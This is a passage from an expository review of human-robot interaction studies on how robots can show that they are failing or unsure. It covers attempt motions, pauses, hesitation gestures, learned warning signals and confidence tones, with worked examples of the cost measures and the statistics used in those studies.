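The measure d has to balance two demands. A movement in exactly the right direction is useless if it is too small to see, while a large movement in the wrong direction misleads. Let v be the movement that a body point makes, w the movement it should imitate and θ the angle between them. Kwon and colleagues compared three measures:

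- the squared distance, ‖v − w‖²
- the negative dot product, −‖v‖ ‖w‖ cos θ
- a projected measure, −‖v‖ ‖w‖ (cos θ)^k

The measures have minus signs because the robot minimises the cost. With k = 1, the projected measure equals the negative dot product, and a larger k gives direction more weight.

Suppose w is 10 cm straight up. The elbow can move either 6 cm straight up, or 8 cm up and 8 cm sideways, which is 11.3 cm at 45 degrees. The table leaves out the minus signs, so a high score is good except in the top row.

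| Measure | 6 cm straight up | 8 cm up and 8 cm sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (lower is better) | 16 | 68 |
| Dot product | 60 | 80 |
| Projected measure, k = 3 | 60 | 40 |
| Projected measure, k = 9 | 60 | 5 |

The dot product multiplies the upward part of the movement by 10 and ignores the sideways part, so the diagonal movement scores 80 and the straight one 60. With k = 3, the projected measure multiplies the diagonal movement's score by (cos 45°)², or one half, which lowers it to 40. The straight movement's score stays at 60 because its angle is zero and the cosine of zero is 1.

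In the simulation, the dot product had the weakness that the example suggests, producing an exaggerated lift in which the elbow twisted in towards the middle of the body. The squared distance picks the straight movement in the example, but it treats any movement beyond the 10 cm target as an error, even though a larger movement is easier to see. With this measure, the robot barely moved when it tried to push the shelf. The projected measure gave clear movements for both tasks.

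Kwon and colleagues set k to 9 when comparing the measures and to 3 for the motions in their user studies. The value must be odd because an even k would remove the sign of the cosine, and moving the elbow 6 cm down would then score as well as moving it 6 cm up.

Computing an attempt motion took half a second on average when the robot's base stayed still and a few seconds when it could move. A robot that discovers mid-task that it is stuck could therefore compute one on the spot.

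### What viewers recognised

After the attempt, the robot reverses the movement to return to where it began, and can then try again. Two online studies, each with 60 people, tested the timing and repetition of these movements. In the timing study, participants saw a fast, a moderate and a slow attempt, each followed by a return at moderate speed. The fast attempt got the best ratings, and 58% ranked it first. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the contrast in speed marks the attempt as the purposeful part, on which the robot spends more energy. Speed can also affect how confident a robot seems. The repetition study compared one attempt with three, and people found both the robot's goal and the cause of its failure clearer with three.

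The researchers had told participants in the timing study what the robot was trying to do and why it could not. The participants were therefore judging how well a movement fit a known explanation, which is easier than working out the explanation from the movement.

The main study tested whether 120 people could tell what a robot was trying to do and why it couldn't. Each person watched a simulated robot in one of the five tasks. Half saw attempt motions, and the rest saw repeated failure, in which the arm backed away from the point where it got stuck and then returned to it. Speeds and the number of repetitions were the same in both conditions. Participants then ranked four possible goals and five possible causes of the failure.

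With attempt motions, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% for repeated failure. Ratings of the correct goal improved most in the two tasks where the robot pushed a shelf. A hand resting against a shelf reveals less about the robot's goal than one closing around a cup.

The correct cause had a mean rank of 3.02 with repeated failure and 1.98 with attempt motions. Ordering the five causes at random would give an average of 3, so repeated failure did no better than guessing. An average of 1 was hard to reach because the list also included a plausible alternative, that the robot was not strong enough. Viewers who put those two causes at the top in random order would average 1.5. Participants also described the goal and the cause in their own words before seeing the options, and they were right significantly more often with attempt motions.

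Afterwards, each participant saw the other kind of motion and rated both robots. They considered the robot with attempt motions more trustworthy and a better teammate, and they were more willing to help it and to work with it in future. These differences were all highly significant, but participants were comparing the robots directly, which tends to magnify contrasts. By then they had also read the robot's goal and the cause of its trouble in the questionnaire, so they could have rated the attempt motions higher for matching that explanation.

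### From recognising the cause to helping

Participants in the main study only watched videos, so the only hint that attempt motions would bring help is that people said they were willing to give it, which is weak evidence. Kobayashi and Yamada instructed everyone in their experiment to help the robot if it needed help, but eight of 17 people never did.

The study also compared the attempt motion with only one alternative, repeated failure, which was the leading automatic method at the time. It did not test whether an attempt motion does better than a warning light or a short sentence such as "this is too heavy for me".

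By design, the method does not distinguish a cup that is too heavy from a robot that is too weak. This hardly matters for the cup on the table, because the partner picks it up in both cases, but it matters for the next one. If this cup was unusually heavy, the partner can leave the robot to carry on, but if the arm is weak, the partner should expect more trouble. With the locked cabinet, the ambiguity also affects the immediate response. A partner who thinks the robot is too weak will pull on the door instead of getting the key.

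The inputs to the optimisation problem are the pose where the gripper got stuck, the pose it should have reached, and the robot's shape and surroundings, but not the cause of the failure. If a software error kept the gripper from rising, the robot could perform the same lifting motion as it would for a heavy cup, and its partner would wrongly conclude that the cup was heavy. The robot therefore has to diagnose the problem before it starts the motion.

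A robot cannot show every limit by imitating the movement it failed to make. If it cannot see the cup, it has no pose x_d to aim for. If the cup is too wide for the gripper, the fingers cannot close around it, and the robot cannot imitate that closing with its elbow. Kwon and colleagues therefore exclude failures of perception and grasping from their method, which covers only tasks in which the gripper should have moved to another pose.

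### Later tests of related motions

Later experiments have tested related motions but have not repeated the comparison between attempt motions and repeated failure. For *ELEGNT*, Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025) built a robot at Apple that looks like a desk lamp. They too describe the robot's movement as an optimisation, adding a weighted score for expressiveness to a score for completing the task, but researchers and animators designed the movements by hand.

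In one scene, a user directs the robot lamp to a place it cannot reach. The plain version moves as far as it can, then reports the error aloud. The expressive version pauses, stretches at its limit to show effort, looks back at the user and shakes its head before speaking. For this scene, the 21 people who watched videos of the robot did not rate the expressive version significantly higher for intelligence, engagement or their own willingness to interact with it.

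One viewer thought the robot seemed to struggle even in the plain version, so an ordinary reach towards something too far away may already show part of the problem. Both versions also ended with a spoken message, so the extra movement could add little to the explanation. The result doesn't contradict the findings on attempt motions, because Hu and colleagues asked for impressions of the robot and did not test whether people recognised the cause. With 21 viewers, they could also have missed a moderate effect. One participant said of this scene that a robot needs to balance engaging movement against finishing the task quickly.

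Ngo (2024) tested a wider range of failures in person for a master's thesis. A robot moving blocks explained that a block was out of reach or the wrong size, that its grasp had failed or that it had a problem with perception. It used head movements alone or combined them with arm movements, projected images or speech. Participants preferred speech to the non-verbal explanations. Their preference doesn't show that they would have stepped in at better moments with speech, but speech has an advantage for perception failures because "I can't see the block" is hard to act out with an arm.

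## Pauses, speed and hesitation as signs of doubt

An attempt motion imitates a movement that the robot can't complete. A robot that isn't sure which block its user meant has no such movement to imitate, because nothing is stopping its arm. It can still reach for a block but slow down, stop partway or draw back. People read these changes as doubt in each other, and a series of experiments has tested whether they do the same with robots.

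### The same path at different speeds

A robot arm's movement has a path, the sequence of positions it passes through, and a timing, when it reaches each one. Planning software mostly works on the path and leaves the timing to the controller. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) varied only the timing. They made 20 versions of a movement in which a small arm carried a cup from a table to the point where a person would take it. The arm moved fast or slowly, changed speed up to twice, and sometimes stopped on the way.

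Zhou and colleagues began with open questions to avoid suggesting doubt. Each of 61 people watched eight versions, described the robot and guessed what was in the cup. Many answers were about how smooth or jerky the motion was, but words such as "careful", "deliberate", "hesitant" and "indecisive" formed the largest group. The researchers tried to separate the words for a capable robot taking its time from those for an incapable one dithering, but they warn that the two are hard to tell apart.

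Two further experiments, with 40 people each, used seven-point scales. Stopping on the way made the robot seem less competent, less confident and less natural. Moving faster made it seem more confident, but this effect was smaller than that of stopping, and speed did not significantly affect how competent it seemed. More changes of speed also lowered the ratings. The best-rated pattern was to start fast and then slow down, and participants commented that the robot was slowing to hand the cup over smoothly. A designer who wants to show doubt through slow movement should therefore probably not use it in the last part of a reach, because slowing down there looks skilful.

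People also judged the cup to be heavier when the arm moved slowly, whereas stopping had no significant effect on their estimates. If a robot slows down because it may have the wrong cup, its partner could conclude that the cup is too heavy for it, a mistake that a pause is less likely to cause.

### Why a pause looks like doubt

Participants said the pauses made the robot look as if it was planning or trying to locate something. Zhou and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model of an onlooker. The onlooker assumes that the robot gathers information as it moves and balances the time it spends against how sure it will be at the end.

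The model measures how sure the robot is by its precision τ, the inverse of the variance of its belief. The robot starts with precision τ_0 and finishes with

τ_f = τ_0 + Σ (T_{i+1} − T_i) τ_obs / (1 + r‖v_i‖),

where T_i is the time at which the arm reaches point i on its path and v_i is its velocity there. A robot standing still gains τ_obs every second, and r controls how quickly the gain shrinks as the arm speeds up. The onlooker expects the robot to keep down the cost

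C = kT_N + 1/τ_f,

where T_N is the total time and k sets the price of a second. The probability of a timing is proportional to e^(−λC), so cheap timings are likely and expensive ones are not. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the robot started out sure (τ_0 = 1) or unsure (τ_0 = 0.5).

The model has to link information to speed because the versions with a stop took no longer overall than those without. If information arrived at a constant rate, stopping would make no difference. The value of r that best fitted people's ratings was 100, so an arm moving at half a radian per second would gather only 2% as much information each second as a stationary one.

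To see how the inference works, take the fitted values k = 0.6 and λ = 12.9. Suppose that a one-second stop adds 1 to the robot's precision and one second to its journey, and that moving adds no information. The costs, leaving out the travel time that both options share, are:

| | Without a stop | With a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that starts out sure | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Robot that starts out unsure | 2.00 | 1.27 |

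Stopping wastes a little time if the robot is sure, but is well worthwhile if it is unsure. If an onlooker considers these the only two possibilities and equally likely, seeing the robot stop raises the probability that it is unsure from 50% to 82%.

Across the eight timings from the two rating experiments, the model's output correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings of confidence. Zhou and colleagues had searched 1,000 combinations of three parameters to fit these eight data points, so they repeated the search on random data as a check, and the correlation averaged only 0.3. They had not yet used the model to create new timings and test those on people. The inference also assumes that a robot has no reason to stop if it knows what it is doing, but real robots may stop for other reasons.

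### A robot that slows down when it is less sure

Zhou and colleagues chose the stops themselves, so the stops did not reflect any uncertainty computed by the robot. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, connected a robot's timing to its own estimate of which object the user meant. Their robot, a converted milling machine with an electromagnet, picked up puzzle pieces and put them down following spoken instructions in German. With each word it recognised, the software updated the probability that the user meant each piece. Its confidence was the difference between the two highest probabilities, so if a green piece had a probability of 0.55 and a blue one 0.30, the confidence was 0.25.

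In one version, the robot moved at a speed proportional to a running average of its confidence. It then waited over the piece for

3 × (1 − confidence)

seconds, which comes to 2.25 seconds in the example. In the other version, it always moved at full speed and waited 1.5 seconds. With both versions, the user could object and the robot would change course.

Eleven people watched videos of a woman instructing the robot. After each piece, they rated how well the robot had understood and how confident it was. Their confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the robot's internal measure when the timing was variable and 0.40 when it was fixed. Ratings of understanding matched the internal measure closely in both versions (0.92 and 0.84), presumably because viewers could hear the corrections and see the robot change course.

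Viewers could therefore tell how unsure the robot was, not just that it was unsure. However, the 88 ratings for each version came from only 11 people judging the same eight clips. The robot's confidence about where to put a piece also depended only on time. It stayed at 1 until four seconds after the robot's last action, then fell to 0.05 by the tenth second. During those moves, the robot was showing how long it had waited for an instruction, which is a poor guide to whether it had understood one.

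The wait over a piece could help even a user who doesn't see it as a sign of doubt. It gives the user up to three seconds to object before the magnet picks up the wrong piece, and it lasts longest when a mistake is most likely. The study's participants only watched, so the results don't show whether users would use that time.

### Hesitating over who goes first

When two people reach for the same pen, one hand often stops short and draws back. Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, recorded such movements and used their shared pattern of acceleration to specify a trajectory for a robot, called the acceleration-based hesitation profile. An arm that follows it avoids a collision, as an emergency stop would. In one form of the gesture, the arm returns at once to where it started. In another, it hovers jerkily for a moment and completes the reach if the object becomes free.

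People recognised the gesture as hesitation both when they observed the robot and when they worked with it. But compared with the abrupt stops typical of industrial robots, it made no significant difference to the team's performance or to what people thought of the robot.

A later design, described in *Negotiating with robots* (Moon, 2017), had more effect. Its trajectory generator reacts to the person in real time, so that the robot and the person can settle by movement alone who goes first. In experiments where both often needed the same thing at once, this negotiation resolved conflicts faster and significantly improved the result on the shared task, without putting the person at risk. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (Moon, Hashmi and colleagues, 2021) compared a robot using the generator with one that merely stopped, and the results favoured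 the generator.

Unlike most work on expressive timing, these experiments measured what people did. However, the gesture expresses doubt about who should go first, not about whether the robot will succeed. If a robot hesitates because the partner's hand is in the way, the partner should go first or leave the object to the robot. If it hesitates because it may drop the cup, the partner should get ready to help, but someone who thinks the robot is giving way to them will wait instead.

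### Composing doubt from simple movements

Zhou and colleagues worked with stops and changes of speed, and Moon with a single gesture. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) set out a general method for showing that a robot is unsure of what it perceives. They describe the robot's behaviour by its commitment and vigilance, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Commitment is 1 when the robot moves towards its goal, 0 when it stops and −1 when it withdraws. Vigilance measures how much of its movement goes into looking around and checking.

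A robot with full commitment expresses confidence when its vigilance is lowest and curiosity when its vigilance is highest. In curiosity, it approaches the object while inspecting it. Hesitance is in the middle of both scales, near zero. In fear, the robot withdraws and watches closely. In inactivity, it neither acts nor watches, so there is no movement.

To connect the dimensions to how a movement looks, Bector and colleagues use Laban Movement Analysis, a system that grew out of the choreographer Rudolf Laban's work on describing human movement. It characterises the effort in a movement by four factors, which they score from −1 to 1: weight W (light to strong), time T (sustained to sudden), flow F (free to controlled) and space S (indirect to direct). Then

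C = c_1 W + c_2 T and V = v_1 F − v_2 S,

where the two coefficients in each formula are positive and add up to 1.

The formula for commitment doesn't suit fear very well. Pure fear has a commitment of −1, which requires a light and sustained movement, yet the fearful robot in the study jerks backwards. Sudden movement raises commitment, and if the coefficients are equal, a fully sudden movement cannot score below 0. Bector and colleagues do say that real motions are mixtures that seldom match the pure states, but the formulas are still more useful for thinking about movement than for calculating it.

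The next step deals with quantities a robot can measure. Let g be the line from the gripper to its goal, ĝ the direction of that line and v the gripper's velocity. The velocity splits into progress towards the goal, ρ, and the rate at which the gripper moves around it, ω:

ρ = v · ĝ and ‖ω‖ = ‖v − ρĝ‖ / ‖g‖.

Suppose the gripper is half a metre from a cup, moving towards it at 6 cm per second and sideways at 8 cm per second. The speed towards the cup is its progress, which expresses commitment. The sideways motion changes the direction to the cup by 0.08/0.5 = 0.16 radians per second, or about 9 degrees. Moving around the cup in this way expresses vigilance, because it gives the camera on the robot's wrist a new view without bringing the gripper any closer. The gripper points at the cup throughout, since Bector and colleagues expect people to see it as the robot's face and the camera as its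 eyes.

Five basic movements follow from this split:

- approach, straight towards the goal
- pause, with the gripper at rest
- retreat, straight back along the same line
- probe, around the goal at a constant distance
- twitch, in which the arm moves or the gripper rolls while it stays in place and keeps pointing at the goal

A slow, wide twitch looks like a tilt of the head, and a fast, small one looks like a shiver. The researchers combined these movements into four motions with the following settings.

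| Setting | Confident | Curious | Hesitant | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration of approach (m/s²) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Pauses | 1 of 1.67 s | 2 of 1.25 s | 5 of 1.67 s | 4 of 1.25 s |
| Retreats | none | none | 3 of 5 cm | 1 of 6 cm |
| Peak acceleration of retreat (m/s²) | – | – | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Sideways look | none | 20° | none | none |
| Shiver | none | none | none | 6° |

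The hesitant robot stands still for more than eight seconds during a single reach, compared with less than two for the confident one. Eight seconds is a long delay to add to every doubtful movement, but a partner may need roughly that long to notice that something is wrong and respond.

### What viewers saw in the four motions

Three movement experts assessed early versions of the motions on a physical arm, and the researchers used their feedback to adjust the settings. The researchers then showed computer animations to 55 people online. Each person watched all four motions side by side, described them in their own words, and then chose a label for each from six options: confident, curious, hesitant, fearful, "none" and "other".

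For each motion, viewers picked the intended label more often than any other. Forty-seven people (85%) picked it for the confident motion, 29 (53%) for the curious one, 34 (62%) for the hesitant one and 38 (69%) for the fearful one. Picking from the six options at random would be right 17% of the time, but Bector and colleagues point out that viewers could have worked out some labels by elimination. Assigning the four main labels at random, one to each motion, would be right 25% of the time, and all four results are well above that too. The free descriptions were consistent with these results, although the most common word for the hesitant motion was "confused".

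Fourteen people mistook the hesitant motion for a fearful one, but a partner would probably react to both in much the same way, because a robot in either state looks unready to go on. Thirteen mistook the curious motion for a hesitant one, which is worse because a curious robot is already collecting the information it lacks and the partner can leave it alone.

The same people then compared pairs of animations that differed in one setting and judged which showed a named state more strongly. In 13 of 20 comparisons, they significantly preferred one of the two:

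- The robot looked more confident with a shorter pause (46 people against 2) and a brisker approach (49 against 1).
- It looked more curious when it tilted its gripper or looked further to the side or up and down.
- It looked more hesitant with longer pauses, a gentler approach, and longer or more frequent retreats. Five retreats beat one by 54 to 1.
- It looked more fearful with longer or more frequent pauses, more retreats and a gentler approach.

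Almost the same settings make a robot look hesitant and frightened, so a designer who lengthens the pauses to show more doubt will also make the robot look more frightened. The two features meant to distinguish fear from hesitance, the abrupt retreat and the shiver, had no significant effect on how fearful the robot looked. The difference between the two shivers, 8 and 12 degrees, may have been too small to see in a video.

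Bector and colleagues also have no method yet for calculating the values from how unsure the robot is, so designers set them by hand. Hough and Schlangen's formula for the waiting time is much cruder, but it uses the robot's own estimate of its uncertainty.

### Retreats, and hesitation taught by dancers

Another Laban-based study, *Employing Laban Shape for Generating Emotionally and Functionally Expressive Trajectories* (Bangalore Raghu, Lohrmann and colleagues, 2025), isolates the effect of drawing back. The researchers designed two hesitant motions for a robot arm, one along straight lines and one along curves. In both, the arm backed up at intervals. They also designed a shy motion with the same posture and style as the straight hesitant one but without the retreats. The 49 people in the analysis watched videos and rated the hesitant arm as less competent, less intelligent and less likeable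 than the shy one.

The researchers take the low competence ratings as evidence that the motion shows viewers the robot is unlikely to succeed. But people rated an angry motion about as low, so a low rating isn't specific to doubt. Viewers also described each motion in their own words, which avoids the problem of choosing from a list. The researchers then converted the words into scores for pleasantness, intensity and dominance, which don't show how many people thought the robot was unsure.

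The cue can be worth using even though it makes the robot less likeable. A partner benefits more from being ready to help when the robot is about to drop something than from liking it a little more.

Some of the same researchers have since collected hesitant movements from professional dancers. *Dance2Hesitate* (Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues, 2026) includes 66 recordings of 11 dancers guiding a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. Fourteen dancers also performed 84 reaches with their own arms and 70 whole-body movements. The reaches all had the same start and target, so the differences between them come mainly from the doubt the dancer was trying to show and from personal style.

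A model trained on these recordings could let a robot vary its hesitancy on a continuous scale, which would suit a system that represents its confidence as a number. However, the labels record what the dancers intended, and onlookers have not rated the movements. A person working with the robot may not notice hesitancy that a dancer intended as "slight".

### What else a pause can mean

When a robot arm stops, its human partner has to work out why. In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu and colleagues say that a pause can suggest caution, uncertainty or deference in one setting and malfunction or obstruction in another. They therefore keep the robot and the task fixed for now and plan to extend the work to other settings later. This makes the recordings comparable, but it doesn't help a partner whose robot does several jobs in one room.

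A robot's stop can confuse people who have no time to study it. *Walking with Robots* (2026) analyses video of an airport cleaning robot that got caught in a stream of passengers at a gate and halted. Some passengers also stopped briefly, unable to tell whether the robot was giving way or about to go, and then walked around it. At that point the robot set off again, into the path of a mother and child, who had to hurry to get past.

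Even when people find a stop meaningful, they may not interpret it as its designer intended. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) asked eight men to move a piece in a board game while showing that they wanted their opponent to capture it. Most of them paused for longer before lifting the piece. When a small robot arm paused at that point for two seconds instead of 0.2, ten onlookers rated it as more intelligent. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, however, a stop had made the robot seem less competent. The results may differ because a player who pauses before lifting a piece seems to be thinking, while an arm that stops halfway across the table seems unsure where to go.

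Tashiro and colleagues also compared the physical arm with video. People rated the physical arm as more confident when it approached faster, and the arm on video as more confident when it lifted faster, but neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level. Timing significantly changed ratings of how intelligent and lifelike the robot seemed only when people watched the physical arm. The researchers conclude that a robot's presence strengthens timing cues, which would mean that the many video studies underestimate them. The evidence for this is thin, because only three of the 84 comparisons (six altered timings, seven ratings and two forms of presentation) passed the 5% level, and about four should do so by chance.

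Extra movement can also be misread. One person who saw Hu and colleagues' robot lamp thought that moving for no apparent reason suggested the robot wasn't paying attention. A robot that looks at a cup from several sides could give the same impression, although keeping its gripper pointed at the cup should help.

We can use the formula for alarms to calculate the effect of this ambiguity. Suppose a pause replaces the alarm in the earlier example and also comes before 60% of failures in a robot that fails one time in ten. The alarm was worth acting on with false alarms in 15% of successful runs. But if the robot pauses in 30% of successful runs, because its software is slow to compute the next movement or because it often lets people pass, the chance of failure after a pause is only 18%. This is below the 20% threshold, so the partner should not step in. Designers therefore have as much reason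 to remove accidental pauses as to add deliberate ones.

A robot that draws back smoothly while reaching for an object probably hasn't crashed, because a crashed robot is unlikely to reverse along its path that way. It may still be giving way out of politeness, since people make much the same movement when they give way over a shared object. The partner may be able to rule this out if their own hands are nowhere near the object.

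### From recognising doubt to acting on it

Even for a partner who recognises the doubt, deciding to step in is much harder than choosing "hesitant" from a list. The viewers in Bector and colleagues' study knew that the robot would express something, had nothing else to do, and could replay each motion as often as they liked. A partner at work has to notice the motion while doing another job, decide whether it means anything, and judge whether helping is worth the interruption.

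The researchers mostly concede this. Hough and Schlangen say people can hardly rate a robot's confidence in the middle of an urgent task, and suggest using measures such as the user's gaze or tone of voice instead. Bector and colleagues propose experiments in which a person shares a task with a physical robot. Bangalore Raghu, Lohrmann and colleagues suggest testing hesitation where mistakes are costly, for instance when a robot hands over something sharp or fragile.

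A few studies have measured behaviour, including Moon's experiments on who goes first. Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) describe earlier work by Romat and colleagues, in which a robot's head gestures conveyed its limitations during a joint task and users responded more quickly. But the novice operators in the tunnels showed that responding sooner is not always better.

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) is a field study that recorded passers-by helping an urban robot, but the robot expressed its doubt in words. People could look through a peephole at a screen that described what the robot was unsure about. They stepped in to help 29 times, and in 27 of those cases they had read the screen and offered help that fitted the description. Four people physically cleared the robot's path. The counts don't prove that the text caused the help, because people who were already inclined to help may have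 been more likely to look. But the text let people read what the robot was unsure about, which a pause could not have shown them.

None of these experiments tested whether pauses, slowness or retreats help people step in when a robot is about to fail and hold back when it is not. Such a test needs a robot whose hesitation depends on its real chance of failure, and a partner who can intervene but loses something by intervening wrongly. Hough and Schlangen's robot already varied its timing with its confidence and let users correct it. Researchers could have participants instruct this robot, then count the mistakes they stopped in time and the correct moves they interrupted.

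## Warning signals whose meaning the partner learns

People can read a robot's pause or retreat as doubt the first time they see it, because they have seen other people pause or retreat when unsure. A robot can also use a signal that means nothing to a newcomer, such as a tap on the table, if its partner has the chance to learn what tends to follow it.

### How people learn that one event predicts another

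Picking up such a link from experience, without anyone explaining it, is known as contingency learning. Psychologists usually describe the strength of the link with a quantity called ΔP, which *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* defines from a count of how often two events occur together and apart. For a robot's signal and its mistakes,

ΔP = P(mistake | signal) − P(mistake | no signal).

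Suppose a robot carries 100 cups, one at a time, and drops 10. It taps the table before 10 of the trips, and eight of those end in a drop. The chance of a drop is 80% after a tap and about 2% otherwise, so ΔP, the difference between the two, is about 0.78. If the robot instead taps before 50 trips and drops the cup on five of them, the chance is 10% with or without a tap, and ΔP is zero.

People detect real links of this kind well and are sensitive to their strength, according to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*. But they also tend to see a link when ΔP is zero. In the example, a partner would still see five taps followed by a broken cup, and might remember those better than the 45 taps followed by nothing.

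A partner also needs to see failures to learn what a warning means. If a robot drops one cup in 500, a partner who watches 100 journeys has an 82% chance of seeing no drops, and without seeing one can't learn what the tap means. The method therefore suits robots that fail fairly often, or partners who can watch some failures before the real work starts.

People learn when to expect trouble even from robots that give no signal. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes people using a robot that makes coffee. Some had seen it make an error, such as failing to pick up a capsule, and on a later visit they reacted when it got past the same step. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in and gave a thumbs up. Of the people who used the robot repeatedly, 43% reacted this way, but that figure is rough because the study's percentages fit a group as small as seven. Still, the reactions show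 that seeing one error can be enough to make a person watch the step where it happened.

### Head-scratching before a mistake

*Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction* (van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on whether people can learn what a robot's warning gesture means. In one, people watched videos of a simulated robot that made a mistake in seven of 49 trials. The robot's head-scratching predicted the mistakes for one group but had no useful connection with them for the other. The analysis covered 58 people.

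The researchers measured how well people predicted the mistakes by the area under the ROC curve. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar research.) To see what it means, take one trial that ended in a mistake and one that did not, both at random. The area is the probability that the person had expected a mistake more strongly in the trial that went wrong, with ties counting as half. Perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For someone who only answers yes or no, the area is

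(hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2,

so a person who predicted 80% of the mistakes and wrongly expected one in 8% of the other trials would score (0.80 + 0.92)/2 = 0.86.

That was the score of the group for whom the gesture was predictive. The other group scored about 0.46, no better than guessing. The choice of measure matters because mistakes were rare. Someone who never expected a mistake would be right in 42 of the 49 trials (86%) without having learned anything, but their area under the curve would be 0.5.

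The group that saw the predictive gesture clearly learned something that helped them predict. But head-scratching is already a familiar sign of puzzlement, so they may have needed less evidence to learn its meaning than they would for a tap on the table. Results from the other group can't show whether this happened, because recognising a gesture gives no advantage when it carries no information.

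### What heeding the gesture is worth

The 49 trials can show how much a partner would gain by acting on the gesture, if stepping in always works and the penalties are the ones used earlier, 2 for stepping in and 10 for a failure. These penalties are only an illustration, since the viewers had nothing at stake.

Suppose each mistake carries a penalty of 10 and each time the partner steps in carries a penalty of 2. In the video study's 49 trials, a partner who never steps in would get a total penalty of 70 for the robot's seven mistakes. Always stepping in would give 49 × 2 = 98, so without a warning it is better to leave the robot alone. If the partner steps in only after the predictive gesture, the penalty is 2 for every gesture and 10 for every mistake that comes without one. The total is then 24, which is 46 less than for never stepping in.

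If the robot also scratches its head before some trials that would have gone well, each additional false alarm that the partner acts on results in a loss of 2.

| Additional false alarms | Cost of heeding every gesture | Cost of never stepping in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 70 |
| 10 | 44 | 70 |
| 20 | 64 | 70 |
| 23 | 70 | 70 |
| 30 | 84 | 70 |

With 23 more false alarms, a partner gains nothing by acting on the gesture, because only one gesture in five then comes before a mistake, which is the 20% threshold from the cost rule. If the gesture were any less reliable, the partner would do best to ignore it, even though mistakes might still be more common after it than at other times. A signal with a positive ΔP may therefore not be worth acting on, even if the partner has learned it perfectly well.

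The table also shows how unreliable a warning can be and still be useful. With 20 additional false alarms, most of the gestures are false, but the partner still does slightly better by heeding them than by ignoring them.

### Shielding the cups

The other experiment by van den Brule and colleagues let people shield cups from the robot's mistakes. Those who had learned that a gesture predicted a mistake shielded the cups after seeing the gesture. It was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe to be autonomous. The analysis covered 52 people.

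Designers hope for this behaviour because the partner prepares for a failure before it happens and lets the robot carry on. But the effect on accuracy was small. The group with the predictive gesture scored 0.61 and the other group 0.52, a difference that was only marginally significant. The yes-or-no formula would give 0.61 if, for example, people had shielded the cups before 30% of the mistakes and in 8% of the other trials.

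Accuracy may have been lower here (0.61) than in the video study (0.86) because some people had not learned the link, or because they had learned it but reacted too late or decided that shielding was not worth the effort. The scores don't show which of these happened. A clearer gesture would help people who had not learned the link, while people who reacted too late would need an earlier one.

### Trust in a link that may not exist

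People tended to trust the robot more when they thought its gestures warned of mistakes, even if they were wrong. This fits the laboratory finding that people see links when ΔP is zero, and it makes trust a poor test of a warning signal. A robot that scratched its head at random could gain the trust of partners who thought they had found a pattern, and they would then step in and relax at the wrong moments.

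The trust result makes sense because a robot whose mistakes seem predictable is easier for the partner to work with than one that fails without notice, even if both fail equally often. The partner can't observe ΔP directly and has to judge it from memory, but designers can check it from the robot's logs. They should do this before asking anyone how trustworthy the robot seems.

Van den Brule and colleagues name several limits of their work. The introductory videos differed between the conditions, so the groups may have formed different impressions of the robot for reasons other than the gesture. The sample was narrow, and older people or factory workers might learn such a link more slowly or respond to it differently. The researchers also did not measure task performance, so they can say that people shielded the cups after the gesture, but not how much better the person and robot did as a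 team.

### Beeps, lights and slow turns

Only a robot with a head and an arm can scratch its head. In *Proposing Artificial Subtle Expressions as an Intuitive Notification Methodology*, Komatsu, Yamada and colleagues (2010) looked for a signal that almost any machine could produce. They call it an artificial subtle expression, a simple sound, light or movement that accompanies the robot's main message and shows how confident the robot is. It should use only one channel, leave the main message intact and make sense to people who have never come across it.

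In one experiment, 19 students played a treasure-hunting game with a small Lego robot. In each of 20 rounds, a coin was under one of three hills, and the robot suggested which hill to choose. A half-second tone followed, either steady or falling from 400 to 250 hertz. Nobody had told the students about the tones, and they could follow the robot's advice or choose another hill. On average, they rejected 1.73 of the ten suggestions followed by a steady tone and 4.58 of the ten followed by a falling tone.

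During the game, the players did not know whether they had found a coin, so they could not learn the meaning of the tones from their results. The falling tone must therefore have suggested doubt from the start, much as a pause does. After the game, five players said they had noticed the tones and used them, while 14 said they had not noticed them. The 14 still rejected more suggestions with the falling tone than with the steady one, on average 3.43 against 2.28. These averages imply that the other five rejected about 7.8 suggestions with the falling tone and 0.2 with the steady one. Most of the overall effect therefore came from five people who had consciously worked out what the tones meant, and a designer should expect a much smaller effect from a tone that the partner does not notice.

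The robot was right in every round, so each rejection lost the player a coin. The tone changed what people did and, by design, made their results worse in this game. This illustrates why a change in behaviour is not enough to show that a cue helps.

Even an accurate sign of doubt might not be a reason to reject advice. If the robot is right with probability q, a player who follows its advice finds the coin with probability q, while one who rejects it has to pick one of the other two hills and finds the coin with probability (1 − q)/2. Rejecting the advice improves the player's chances only if q is below one third. A robot that is 45% sure has good reason to sound doubtful, but the player should still do what it suggests. A tone that is either steady or falling can't show whether q is below one third unless the designer makes it switch at that point.

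#### Tones compared with words

Komatsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2012) let players see the results in a later experiment, reported in *How Can We Live with Overconfident or Unconfident Systems?* Twenty students each played a similar game three times, with advice from a simulated car navigation system. The system expressed its confidence through the two tones, its manner of speaking (brisk and falling, or slow and rising like a question), or added words equivalent to "definitely" or "I guess so".

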